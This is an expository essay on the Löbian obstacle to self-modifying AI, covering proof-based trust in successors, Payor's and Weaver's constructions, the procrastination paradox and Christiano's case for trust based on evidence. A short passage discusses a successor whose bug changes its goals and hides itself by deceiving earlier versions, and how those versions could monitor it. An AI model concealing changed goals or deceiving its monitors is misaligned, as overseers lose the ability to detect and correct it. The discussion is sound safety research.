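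Fallenstein then considered a long line of successors. The people who approve the first AI cannot study the design of the millionth, because the 999,999th will produce it using principles that no one yet understands. They have to argue from how it will come about. The millionth is safe because the 999,999th builds only safe AIs, the 999,999th does so because the 999,998th builds only AIs that build only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. The first AI will not be clever enough to understand the millionth design either, so it must also be able to reason in this general way.

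Ordinary program verification follows the details of the code. A typical proof might show that a counter goes down each time a loop repeats and that the loop stops when the counter reaches zero. Fallenstein saw no way to extend this kind of proof to a program that builds a program that builds another, which then decides how to use the materials it finds in the world.

Steinhardt doubted that this was the right kind of reasoning and asked for concrete examples, since the ones Steinhardt knew from work in AI and verification all suggested it was not. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI that the obstacle would stop, because nobody could yet write down a realistic self-rewriting AI.

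To find where they disagreed, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to fail or to stop after realising that ordinary human reasoning could not make it confident enough. Steinhardt agreed that the main difference was roughly whether some method closer to human reasoning than to logic could be safe enough and also avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Steinhardt thought human reasoning made such a method likely, while Fallenstein thought one was possible but not very likely and did not know how anyone would find it. Steinhardt left most of the technical points for a later conversation with Paul Christiano.

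Steinhardt and Fallenstein were partly arguing about different successors. Steinhardt's scheme works for a new routine whose behaviour can be bounded by analysing its code. It does not cover a successor that is safe only because its future reasoning will be correct, and Fallenstein's logical point about that kind of successor seems right. It doesn't follow that every self-improving system needs such a successor, or that its approval has to be a proof.

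Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, asked Fallenstein why proofs were the right tool. Fallenstein answered that small risks add up. If the risk at each rewrite is below one in 100 billion, an AI has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting through a billion rewrites. Muehlhauser raised Steinhardt's suggestion of using martingales, a type of random process, to describe systems whose failures tend to occur together. The total risk in such systems can stay low over very long periods. Fallenstein accepted that this allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but thought most rewrites would still need extreme confidence. Experiments can't provide that confidence, because nobody can test how an early rewrite will turn out once the AI has spread through the solar system. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that could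 provide it.

Even so, Fallenstein expected a real AI to prove how its program behaves on ideal hardware, not that its actions have good outcomes. It would then use probabilities and error correction to deal with the real machine.

### What the builder may leave unpredicted

The Vingean principle says that a parent should not have to predict its successor's exact actions. Fallenstein's argument about the millionth descendant applies this principle to a long chain of successors. A check at run time satisfies the principle because the system waits for a proposal and then checks the proof, without predicting anything. The principle is therefore no objection to per-action checking as long as every action goes through the checker. The difficulty arises when the builder has to decide before the proposals exist, as it does with the factory's computer.

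Waiting does not remove every difficulty, because the value of an ordinary action can also depend on later choices. In one simple game, for example, agents take turns choosing whether to quit, explode or continue. Quitting ends the game with no further payoff, and exploding ends it with a loss of 10. Continuing earns 1 for the first agent, 1/2 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on. The payoffs are shared, so the agents would earn 2 if they all continued forever.

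Each agent searches for PA-proofs that an action guarantees at least a certain payoff, starting with the highest payoff on its list, and takes the first action for which it finds one. Suppose the next agent begins by looking for a proof that exploding pays more than −10. No such proof exists if PA is consistent, so the next agent won't explode. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the current agent cannot prove that the next one won't explode, and it quits if its list includes a payoff of 0. If every agent instead begins by looking for a proof that continuing guarantees a modest payoff, a proof based on Löb's theorem shows that they all continue. Whether an agent trusts its successor therefore depends on the order in which the agents search for proofs, which seems a poor basis for trust in a long line of successors.

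A machine that stays behind a fixed checker can avoid this problem if its specification requires a proof that the action would be at least as good as the fallback action, assuming the machine took only fallback actions afterwards. This theorem doesn't involve what the checker will accept later, so proving it doesn't require trust in future proofs. For any fixed number of steps, the designers can then reason outside T, working backwards from the last step, to conclude that the machine does at least as well as it would by always falling back.

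The rule can reject the first step of a profitable plan. Suppose the machine could buy flour for $5 and later bake a cake worth $20, and its fallback is to do nothing. Buying the flour fails the test, because the machine would lose $5 if it then did nothing. The suggester would have to propose buying the flour and baking the cake as a single plan. The rule doesn't help with the factory's computer, because the new computer will go on acting even if the old machine returns to its fallback.

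### Keeping part of the system fixed

Weaver's suggestion that a machine should be able to rewrite its proof-finding methods, but not its checker, works well for a single machine. Another participant in the 2013 discussion described a case that shows why the checker's location matters. A robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A flawless safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the robot edit its whole program, including the module, as long as the module approves each edit. The participant asked whether the module would let the robot replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

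The required proof depends on the specification. If the new program only has to be as safe as the old one, proving that both sorting routines always return the same results may be enough, since the two programs would then choose the same actions unless the difference in speed mattered. If the module has to show that the new program will never press the button, it must also prove that the future verdicts of a module just like itself will be reliable, even though the edit changes only sorting. Keeping the module outside the editable code removes this problem, because every later plan still has to pass the same module.

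Fallenstein also thought that some parts of an AI need more protection than others. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that an AI might judge its image-processing methods partly by experience, because it can recover from mistakes there, but that it should not judge the code that checks future rewrites this way. Fallenstein still expected the AI to prove theorems about all of its parts, and did not propose leaving that code fixed.

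In an online discussion of later work on trust between agents and their successors, one participant suggested keeping the top-level learning algorithm fixed while the system it produces becomes very powerful, as happens in current deep learning. Researchers could then look for guarantees about one algorithm without having to solve unlimited self-improvement. A researcher replied that without knowing what algorithm the learning process has produced, nobody can rule out that the system contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. The researcher added that proving what the process would eventually settle on isn't enough, because interesting learning systems would take too long to get there. The participant answered that a good guarantee would already show that such inner agents were contained, but conceded that getting one would be very hard.

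A fixed level controls only what runs under it, so neither version covers the factory's computer. The designers could forbid the system from building anything that acts without passing through the existing checker. This is safe if they can define the ban properly, so that it covers sending code to a stranger as well as ordering a machine. But the system could then expand onto new hardware only if the old checker controlled every new device.

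The designers could instead require each new machine to have its own copy of the checker. T can prove that a design includes the copy, just as it can prove line 3 in the derivation, but it still cannot derive line 4. To allow the machine, the designers would have to change the specification so that having the copy counts as acceptable in itself.

### Trust that stays outside the theory

An essay on the obstacle argues, more radically, that an agent needs to trust its logic but doesn't need to prove that the trust is justified. Any agent that acts on its proofs already takes their soundness for granted. The author compares this to a chess program, which follows its rules without containing a statement that they are the correct ones. If agent A relies on its own T-proofs in this way, the author argues, it has the same reason to rely on T-proofs from agent B. The author accepts Löb's theorem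 and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's mathematics, and disputes only that they create an obstacle.

A critic in the comments repeatedly asked what the agent would do differently. If A believes T is sound but its rule for choosing actions doesn't change, the original proof still applies and A can't approve B. If A can use the belief in its reasoning, it is working in a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound", which recreates the tower of theories with only two levels. A can then trust agents that use only T, but not agents that also rely on the extra belief, so it can't approve a copy of itself.

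The author replied that B's beliefs don't matter, and could even be inconsistent, as long as B produces valid T-proofs. The author considered making sure that B then acts as it promised to be a separate but important problem.

This reply supports using B as a source of proofs, which per-action checking already allows. The factory's computer raises the separate problem, because it will act without sending its proofs back to anyone. A builder that acts only on T-proofs cannot approve the computer on the basis of a belief that plays no role in the builder's decisions. The designers are not confined to T, so they can approve it on that basis. They could also inspect each new machine and install its checker themselves, but the system would then have to wait for them before each expansion.

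### Theories that allow general approval

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a parent to give general approval to a child without weakening the child's theory at each generation. Either would let a builder reason about a successor's proofs before anyone switched the successor on.

Their first method uses an endless sequence of theories, U0, U1, U2 and so on, each of which includes PA. In the simplest version, each theory has axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. A parent using U0 could then trust a child using U1, which could trust a grandchild using U2. But U0 can also prove that adding 1 to every index in a U0-proof turns it into a U1-proof. U0 can therefore prove that if U0 proves φ, then U1 proves φ, and so φ is true by the axiom. This means U0 proves its own soundness, which makes it inconsistent.

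Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by adding a condition, or guard, to the axioms of each theory Un:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever U(n+1) proves is true.

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, PA can confirm the guard for any particular n by calculation, so every parent can trust its child. But the argument that made U0 inconsistent now works only if U0 can prove the guard for every n at once. That would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, which U0 cannot do.

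The drawback is that U0 proves something false. It proves that a contradiction would follow if the guard held for every n, and therefore that the guard fails for some n and ZF is inconsistent. An agent that reasoned in U0 might wait forever for a contradiction in ZF to appear.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a later sequence, due to Fallenstein, in which every theory proves only true statements. Each theory can trust the next about claims that something holds for every number, provided a calculation can settle each case. One such claim could be that, for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. Comparisons of expected utility also qualify if the utilities are computable and the agent discounts later ones enough for their sum to stay finite. An agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely, but it gives up general trust in proofs that something will eventually happen,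 such as a proof that someone will press a button at some unspecified time.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call their other method parametric polymorphism. All generations use the same theory, which contains a symbol k for an unknown whole number. Its special axioms state that if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with k − 1 in place of k. Suppose the child acts only after proving that an action is safe for k steps. The parent can then conclude in advance that, if k is greater than 0, whatever the child does will be safe for at least k − 1 steps. The guarantee gets one step shorter, but the child's theory is as strong as the parent's.

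The theory is consistent because k can stand for any whole number. If k is 0, the special axioms hold automatically, since they apply only when k is greater than 0. If all the axioms are true when k is n, then everything the theory proves is true for n, which is what the special axioms require when k is n + 1. So the axioms can be true when k is 1, then when k is 2, and so on.

However, the theory cannot prove that k is greater than 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. Someone outside the system can see that k could be arbitrarily large, but the agent's guarantee is conditional on a number it knows nothing about. It is also unclear what k would mean to an agent that took the theory as a description of the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the method as a technical result, not as the way a real agent should reason.

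## Approving a successor because its choices will come with proofs

A builder can prove that a successor will act only on T-proofs, but not that the conclusions of those proofs will be true. One position between per-action checking and general approval is to approve the successor on the first proof alone, before it makes any choices. In the derivation by Fallenstein and Soares, this means stopping at line 3. The old machine could then order the factory's computer, since T can prove that the design includes a checker.

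Approving a successor because its choices will come with proofs might be a solution or only a lower standard. A toy problem is simple enough to show what a chain of such approvals guarantees.

### The chocolate problem

In 2017 the LessWrong user cousin_it posted *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which describes a program X that answers two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a program Y as its successor, given Y's source code. X is a winner if it takes the chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on for ever. Otherwise X is a loser. To keep computing time out of the problem, X can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence.

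The problem simplifies a game Fallenstein described in 2012 in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. In that game, an opponent picks the programs, the player's score doubles whenever the current program accepts the next one, and the player loses everything if a program self-destructs. Both games reward programs that accept many good successors and no bad ones.

Two kinds of winning program are easy to write. One takes the chocolate and refuses every successor, so it can never improve. The other accepts only successors with source code identical to its own, so it rejects a version of itself with one harmless change.

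A third program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. Call it the direct bot. If PA is sound, the direct bot accepts only winners and is therefore a winner itself. Yet it rejects its own copy:

1. Suppose PA proves that the direct bot is a winner.
2. PA also proves that winners accept only winners, and that the direct bot accepts whatever PA proves to be a winner. So for every Y, PA proves □Win(Y) → Win(Y).
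3. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Win(Y).
4. PA can also work through Y's code and prove that Y is a loser. So PA is inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the direct bot is a winner, and the bot rejects a program identical to itself.

Having X accept Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" fails as a repair, because X then accepts every loser as well as itself. Suppose PA proves the conditional for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and since winners accept only winners, if X is a winner, Y is too. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the conditional has a proof, it holds. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the conditional for every Y.

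The version that cousin_it settled on counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y when PA proves, for every n, that if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either. X trivially accepts itself. The argument that let in the losers no longer works, because if X accepts Y, then X's safety for n + 1 steps implies Y's safety for n steps, but the test requires Y's safety for n steps to follow from X's safety for only n steps. If PA is sound, X is also a winner. X takes the chocolate, so any Y it accepts does too. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so Y can't either, and so on.

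Wei Dai suggested another rule, under which X accepts Y when PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would accept. Both rules compare a successor with X itself, and neither requires X to prove that it is a winner.

### Treating a future proof as enough

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changes the definition of a good program instead. The definition is:

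Good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □Good(Y).

A good program may accept only successors that T proves to be good, whether or not they are in fact good. This definition of "good" refers to itself, but only inside □, so Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences can produce it.

Now take a bot that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □Good(Y). Putting this bot into the definition gives the condition it has to meet:

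for every Y, if □Good(Y), then □Good(Y).

This is trivially true, so T proves that the bot is good, and the bot accepts its own copy. The direct bot needed T to prove □Win(Y) → Win(Y), which by Löb's theorem T cannot do unless it already proves Win(Y). The formula for Payor's bot has □ on both sides of the arrow, so it needs no reflection principle.

According to Payor, the direct bot fails because it looks for one proof of fixed length that all future proofs, however long, can be trusted. The new bot only has to show that whenever a successor comes along, a proof of some length will be available. Payor credits a forum user called Giles with proposing the idea about 13 years earlier.

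By Löb's theorem, T proves that any two predicates satisfying the definition agree. One commenter had worried that many different predicates might satisfy it and that bots using different ones would reject each other, but withdrew the objection because of this result. To see why it holds, suppose T proves that two such predicates always agree. Then T proves a program good in one sense exactly when it proves it good in the other, so by the definition the two predicates agree. T proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the predicates agree.

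A bot's acceptance of its own copy is weak evidence that it solves the real problem, because a program that accepts only its own source code also passes this test. Such a program uses quining, a technique that gives a program access to its own text. When commenters on Fallenstein's game proposed cleverer versions of this, Yudkowsky objected that they treat "modify myself" differently from "do something in the world". An AI that recognised its own code as a special case would have no reason to trust a copy it had built out of transistors.

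*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, a follow-up by cousin_it, gives a stranger example. In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent must answer a hard question about what some program returns and design a successor for the next round. The agent can't run these programs in the time allowed, but it can find PA-proofs of the answers. The winning agent, A, first ignores its question and reasons in PA plus "PA is consistent" to search for a program B that would provably earn the most if every copy of A handed its work to B. The B it finds answers the question by searching for a PA-proof and then names A as the successor.

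Every copy of A picks the same B, so A reproduces itself each round without predicting any answers. But A could just as well drop the search and install a B that copies itself. A's author felt that this was cheating but could not name the principle it broke, and concluded that a better test would require real self-improvement.

Payor's bot does better than this, because it also accepts programs that differ from it. T proves that the new bot accepts every program the direct bot would accept. That is what the direct bot needs to be good in the new sense, so the new bot accepts the direct bot as a successor.

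But it rejects a bot that looks for a proof that a proof exists. Suppose this third bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y when □□Good(Y). To be good, it needs

□□Good(Y) → □Good(Y)

for every Y. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, T can refute Good(Y), so the condition becomes "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves that it is inconsistent, which no sound theory does. Payor takes this as a sign that the bot still has no real trust in its own theory. The definition works because its extra □ lines up with the proof search that the next bot happens to perform, and Payor calls the approach brittle for this reason.

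### What an outside observer must believe

Good(X) is a weaker property than being a winner. Payor notes that an observer who assumes T is sound can infer that X is a winner from Good(X), moving down the chain one successor at a time. For a chain of a given length, a weaker assumption than soundness is enough if Payor's bot accepts X1, X1 accepts X2, and so on up to Xn, and all the answers come from finite computations that T can retrace.

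With one successor, T's consistency is enough to guarantee that X1 takes the chocolate. T proves Good(X1), and therefore proves that X1 takes it. If X1 refused, T could also prove the refusal from the steps of X1's computation, so T would be inconsistent.

With two successors the observer needs more. T proves that X1 is good and, by retracing X1's computation, that X1 accepts X2. So T proves □Good(X2). If X2 refused the chocolate, T would also prove that a T-proof of the refusal exists, and so T would prove its own inconsistency. The observer therefore has to believe that T doesn't prove this. For three successors, the observer has to believe that T doesn't prove that T proves its own inconsistency. In general, a chain of n successors requires the belief that

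□□…□(0 = 1), with n boxes,

is false. Each of these beliefs is stronger than the last, and a consistent T can't prove even the first. Someone who believes that T is sound can accept them all at once.

Even if the bot's theory is consistent, the second successor can be bad. Let T be PA plus "PA is inconsistent", and let X1 be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts every program. T proves that T is inconsistent, so it also proves □Good(Y) for every Y. T therefore proves that X1 is good, and the bot accepts it. X1 then accepts a program that refuses chocolate, although T is consistent and every proof the bot used was valid.

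So the designers need much the same belief as when they installed a checker for individual actions, but it now covers successors that act on their own. This is a gain for the factory's computer, but the builder would have to treat ordinary actions the same way as successors. It can't prove that every motor command will be safe, so the specification would have to require only that each command comes with a T-proof of its safety.

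The drawback is that the builder can conclude less about the world than its designers can. Suppose the builder's plans depend on the new computer delivering parts on time. The builder can prove that the computer will give a delivery date only after finding a T-proof that the parts will arrive by then. But it can't conclude from this that the parts will arrive, so it can't prove that a plan relying on them will work.

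### The box rule

Weaver addresses this gap by changing what a machine may act on. The rule that lets it act on any number of layers, □A, □□A and so on, is not enough, because the machine may prove "A or □A" without proving A or any of these. Intuitively, a proof of "A or □A" should be enough to act on, because either A is true or A has a proof and is therefore true.

For example, let A be "T is consistent". T proves "A or □A", because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A. But a sound T doesn't prove A, and it doesn't prove □A either, since by Gödel's theorem that would amount to proving its own inconsistency. Nor does it prove □□A, or A with any larger number of boxes in front.

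The designers also can't tell the machine to read □A as A wherever it occurs. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. A truth predicate wouldn't help either, because it would produce a contradiction if it applied to sentences about itself, and otherwise it would cover only reasoning that doesn't use it.

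Weaver instead adds a predicate for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics means a proof in the informal sense of a completely convincing argument, not a derivation in one particular formal system. The main principles are:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is assertible, and similarly for "and".
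- If A(n) is assertible for each number n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible.
- If A and "A implies B" are assertible, then B is assertible.

Weaver leaves out the principle "if A is assertible, then A". Accepting it would mean accepting every proof at once, including proofs that use the principle itself. The logic also omits the assumption that every sentence is either assertible or not. With either assumption, the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" would cause a problem similar to the liar paradox.

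A further axiom states that the system's main axioms are all assertible. The system can then go through any of its proofs line by line, showing that each axiom is assertible and that each inference preserves assertibility. This lets it prove the general statement that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the conclusion about a provable statement A is "A is assertible" rather than A itself.

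The box rule then lets the machine act on the result, because whenever A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. This handles the case that the simpler rules could not. From "A or □A", the machine infers that either A holds or A is assertible. Since A also implies that A is assertible, A is assertible in either case and the machine may act. The rule also covers a machine that has proved "for every n, T proves A(n)" but can't prove "A(n) for every n", which the simpler rules do not.

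Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, no matter how many times "it is assertible that" is put in front of the sentence. But if the theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the box rule would then let a machine do anything. Like Payor's chain, this approach relies on the designers' belief, held from outside the system, that the theory is sound.

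To let a second agent act by itself, Weaver introduces a sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂ and so on. The first agent may act when it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, the second when it can prove this for κ₂, and so on. The axioms state that each number is one more than the next, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, but they don't give any of the numbers a value. The first agent can prove that whatever the second proves is assertible. This adds one layer to κ₂ and gives the κ₁ layers the first agent needs, provided it can also prove that the second agent will do something. All the agents use the same theory, so later agents don't need weaker ones. Like parametric polymorphism, the method relies on numbers that the agents know almost nothing about, and Weaver suspects that no ordinary solution exists unless the problem changes.

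### Goals that someone has to reach

Taking the chocolate is something a successor can fail to do at a definite point in the chain. Pressing a button at some time, no matter when, is a different kind of goal. Payor's post doesn't apply its definition to goals of this kind, but the natural extension is easy to write down and test. Let an agent face the same choice at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and define:

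Good(n) ↔ the agent presses the button at step n, or □Good(n + 1).

An agent may then wait if it has a proof that the next step will be good. Löb's theorem makes such proofs available for nothing:

1. Suppose T proves that Good(n) holds for every n.
2. Then for each n, T proves Good(n + 1).
3. So the second half of the definition holds at every step, and Good(n) holds for every n.
4. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if "Good(n) for every n" has a proof, then it holds. By Löb's theorem, T proves that Good(n) holds for every n.

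The derivation never uses a fact about anyone pressing the button. An agent that waits whenever the definition allows waiting will wait forever, with a valid proof at each step.

The chocolate definition avoids this because its two halves are joined by "and". A program that refuses chocolate fails the first half, whatever T proves about its successors. The button definition uses "or" instead, so at every step the agent can substitute a proof about the next step for a press. The soundness of T doesn't guarantee a press. An observer who believes T can conclude that the agent presses at step 0 or that step 1 is good, then that it presses at step 1 or that step 2 is good, and so on, without ever learning that a press must happen.

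This has the same structure as the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves the button to the next because it trusts the next agent's reasoning. It also resembles Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest endless sequence of theories, in which each theory asserts that the next is sound. In both cases the excess trust is in the axioms and makes the theory inconsistent. With Payor's definition, T stays sound and "Good(n) for every n" is true, but the specification is mistaken because it no longer requires anyone to press the button.

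Goals about what must never happen are safer, which is why Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories can handle them. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note on work with Christiano, gives the construction. Each theory is PA plus one axiom stating that the next theory is consistent as long as the current theory's index doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC. Trusting the next theory's consistency is enough for these goals, as it was for the valve that never opens. It isn't enough for the button, because a press could always come later, so no finite calculation can show that nobody ever presses it.

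Each theory in the sequence proves that the next is consistent, something the next theory doesn't prove. But when logicians measure the strength of these theories with ordinals, all the theories beyond some point have the same strength, because ordinals can't keep decreasing forever.

The button problem doesn't depend on proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* recreates it with an imaginary oracle that gives probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below 1, and otherwise may press or not. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 to a press at step n or later. A press after step n would then also have a probability below 1, so the agent at step n would have to press, and the first probability would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. So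 for every n, the oracle must give probability 1 to a press at step n or later, and this is compatible with no agent ever pressing.

A commenter on that post traced the fault to a missing base case. In the argument, each agent leaves the job to the next, and there is no last agent who must do it. In a finite universe, or with a countdown built into the first agent, some agent eventually has to press the button. The same repair works for the button definition. With k steps left, an agent may wait only if T proves that the next agent will be good with k − 1 steps left, and with no steps left, only pressing counts as good. If T is sound, some agent then presses the button by the deadline.

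Discounting later rewards achieves something similar without a fixed date. Fallenstein and Soares replace the endless sum of future rewards with the rewards up to some step plus the most that all later steps could add. If an agent proves that waiting will earn at least a certain positive amount, but no reward ever arrives, the most that later steps could add eventually drops below the proven amount, and a finite calculation refutes the proof's conclusion.

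Another commenter doubted that endless buck-passing could happen in real life, and found it hard to blame a reasoner for getting infinite problems wrong. A participant replied that discounting would probably solve the problem but might misrepresent what people want, and asked whether anyone would think a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. That objection to discounting seems fair, but it matters less for approval by future proofs, because the goal that a civilisation never die out can fail only at some particular time, and Fallenstein's theories can pass such a goal down the chain without discounting.

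## The case for evidence instead of proofs

Payor's bot and Weaver's machines all act only on proofs, though they have to prove different things. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a good reasoner can judge a successor from evidence, as it judges anything else. He thinks a self-improving AI needs neither a proof for each action nor a proof that its successor reasons soundly.

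### Estimating a successor's value

Christiano imagines an agent A that has our values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is considering an outcome in which another agent B exists, which might be a new design or A itself after further observations. A can estimate the value of that outcome as it would any other quantity. If A's estimates have no predictable bias, A will give B's existence about the right weight without having to believe that everything B concludes is true.

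On this view, approving a successor is a special case of deciding under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows. Christiano expects researchers either to solve that problem on the way to human-level AI or to be able to hand it safely to a human-level AI. The argument assumes an agent with good values and good estimates. That is a lot to assume, but Christiano argues that safety researchers should work on getting such an agent.

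Christiano thinks the relevant number of changes is in the tens, and that it is misleading to object that small risks add up over "billions" of rewrites. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply to 1.3¹⁰, which is more than 13. By then the system is so much better at designing AI that its earlier work is obsolete.

A system may still make thousands of small edits, but it can install them in batches. If it waits until the edits add up to a 30 per cent gain in speed, it meanwhile runs at no less than 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of the speed it would have had by installing each edit immediately. Related edits also tend to fail together, so a batch of a thousand has fewer than a thousand independent chances to fail.

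Earlier versions can keep running and watch the later ones. Christiano worries most about a bug that would leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing its goals, and would then conceal itself. Christiano expects that kind of bug to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Even a deceptive program must compute when to deceive, and an earlier version could monitor that computation. If a change brings only a small gain, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one and can judge its finished work.

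Christiano argues that a system trying to make accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. People came to trust their own judgement in the same way, by seeing how often it was right. His argument is a reply to the worry that an AI that lacks a valid pattern of reasoning will treat it as an error and build successors that lack it too.

### Fallenstein's answer

Fallenstein's limit of one in 100 billion for the risk at each rewrite assumed a billion rewrites. With ten rewrites, a risk of one in a thousand at each gives the same chance of getting through them all. Testing can establish the second limit far more easily. By a standard rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would therefore take 3,000 trials without a failure, while showing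 that it is below one in 100 billion would take 300 billion.

Fallenstein replied to Christiano in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, agreeing that ten or twenty watched improvements of 30 per cent each, for a total gain of 13 or 190 times, had a good chance of working if the first agent was the kind Christiano describes. But Fallenstein said the agent's design must be clean enough for its makers to understand, because otherwise an old version couldn't follow a new one's reasoning closely enough to notice a plan to deceive it. The improved agent could then invent a more reliable way of making decisions for use in an intelligence explosion, which is a longer series of more radical self-improvements. Fallenstein did not think that watching and fixing would be reliable enough for that whole series.

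They also disagreed about whether anyone could be confident in the first agent. It would have to pursue the intended goals and reason well about problems unlike any in its tests. Fallenstein worried mainly about the reasoning. Testers can ask an agent to prove fifty theorems, but they can't watch a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many go well. A bad pattern of reasoning might appear too rarely for tests to catch, or only after a smarter successor suggested it. People cope with unfamiliar situations, perhaps because natural selection made human reasoning unusually robust. An engineered system could match people on every test and still fail in situations they would handle.

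Fallenstein therefore wanted something like formal proof on what the post calls the critical path, where a mistake would be catastrophic. For example, an AI writing a database system could choose its algorithms by uncertain reasoning, then use much stricter reasoning to make sure the code meets its specification. A commenter on the post saw no special role for proofs, and thought that reasoning well about new situations was part of predicting the world well, including the AIs one runs.

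Christiano's arithmetic seems right, but it covers only the period until the system surpasses its designers' work. Later rewrites will still need to be justified. The arithmetic supports leaving that job to a more capable system, but not the stronger conclusion that nobody needs to do it.

### Trust as a matter of probability

Löb's theorem restricts agents that want to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof. Christiano's agent instead treats its own judgements like those of wise peers, as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. For example, let X be the sentence "I assign X a probability below 50 per cent". If the agent learns that it has been giving X a probability of 49 per cent, it also learns that X was true, so it revises its earlier judgement.

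Demski and colleagues try to formalize this freedom as theorems. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The second agent can be the first one at a later time. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If success depends only on how the agent behaves, and not on whether it rewrote itself, then every policy that includes a rewrite has an equally good counterpart without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes every decision in one computation never has to trust a later decision.

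An agent that chooses each response separately does have to trust its other decisions, and this can trap it. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and must press again, knowing that this is the second try. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice has less than a one-third chance of being green, red is the better bet, even though pressing green both times pays the most. The second theorem assumes that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues point out that the agent's trust in itself then comes from this bold assumption rather than from how it decides.

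The third theorem replaces that assumption with more detailed ones:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response and cannot force further modifications.
- Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it while already having the changed response.
- If the agent knows only that a later choice will be the best one, it expects at least as much as it would if it knew which choice that was.
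- The response that looks best for one observation alone also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- The agent knows that it will choose by maximising expected utility, but not which action it will choose.

Under these assumptions the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it doesn't have to predict its own later actions. The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and the framework they cite for handling these without contradiction is not computationally feasible.

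The theorems give an agent reason to keep its own design. They don't cover when it should approve a successor with a better design, which is what Christiano's A has to decide about B. They also concern the agent's own expectations, so an agent with poor estimates could trust itself just as firmly.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose a possible replacement for the proof checker in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a proof, the estimator always gives one, though later arguments can change it. For example, a random number up to N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime. If nobody has noticed a connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", the estimator should treat them as independent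 and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. The known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise this estimate by about 30 per cent.

Suppose an argument shows only that there is another argument that a quantity is large. An estimator that trusted itself would raise its estimate at once, much as an agent would like to infer φ from □φ (the statement that φ is provable). Christiano and colleagues think Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this. The estimator treats the argument's existence as evidence that the quantity is large, but it need not give high probability to the implication "if such an argument exists, the quantity is large", which Löb's derivation needs as a premise.

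Such an estimator might conclude that ZFC is almost surely consistent. ZFC can prove that, for every finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC-proof that the set is consistent. If the existence of those proofs is enough evidence for the estimator, it could assign a high probability to each finite set being consistent, and then to all of them being consistent.

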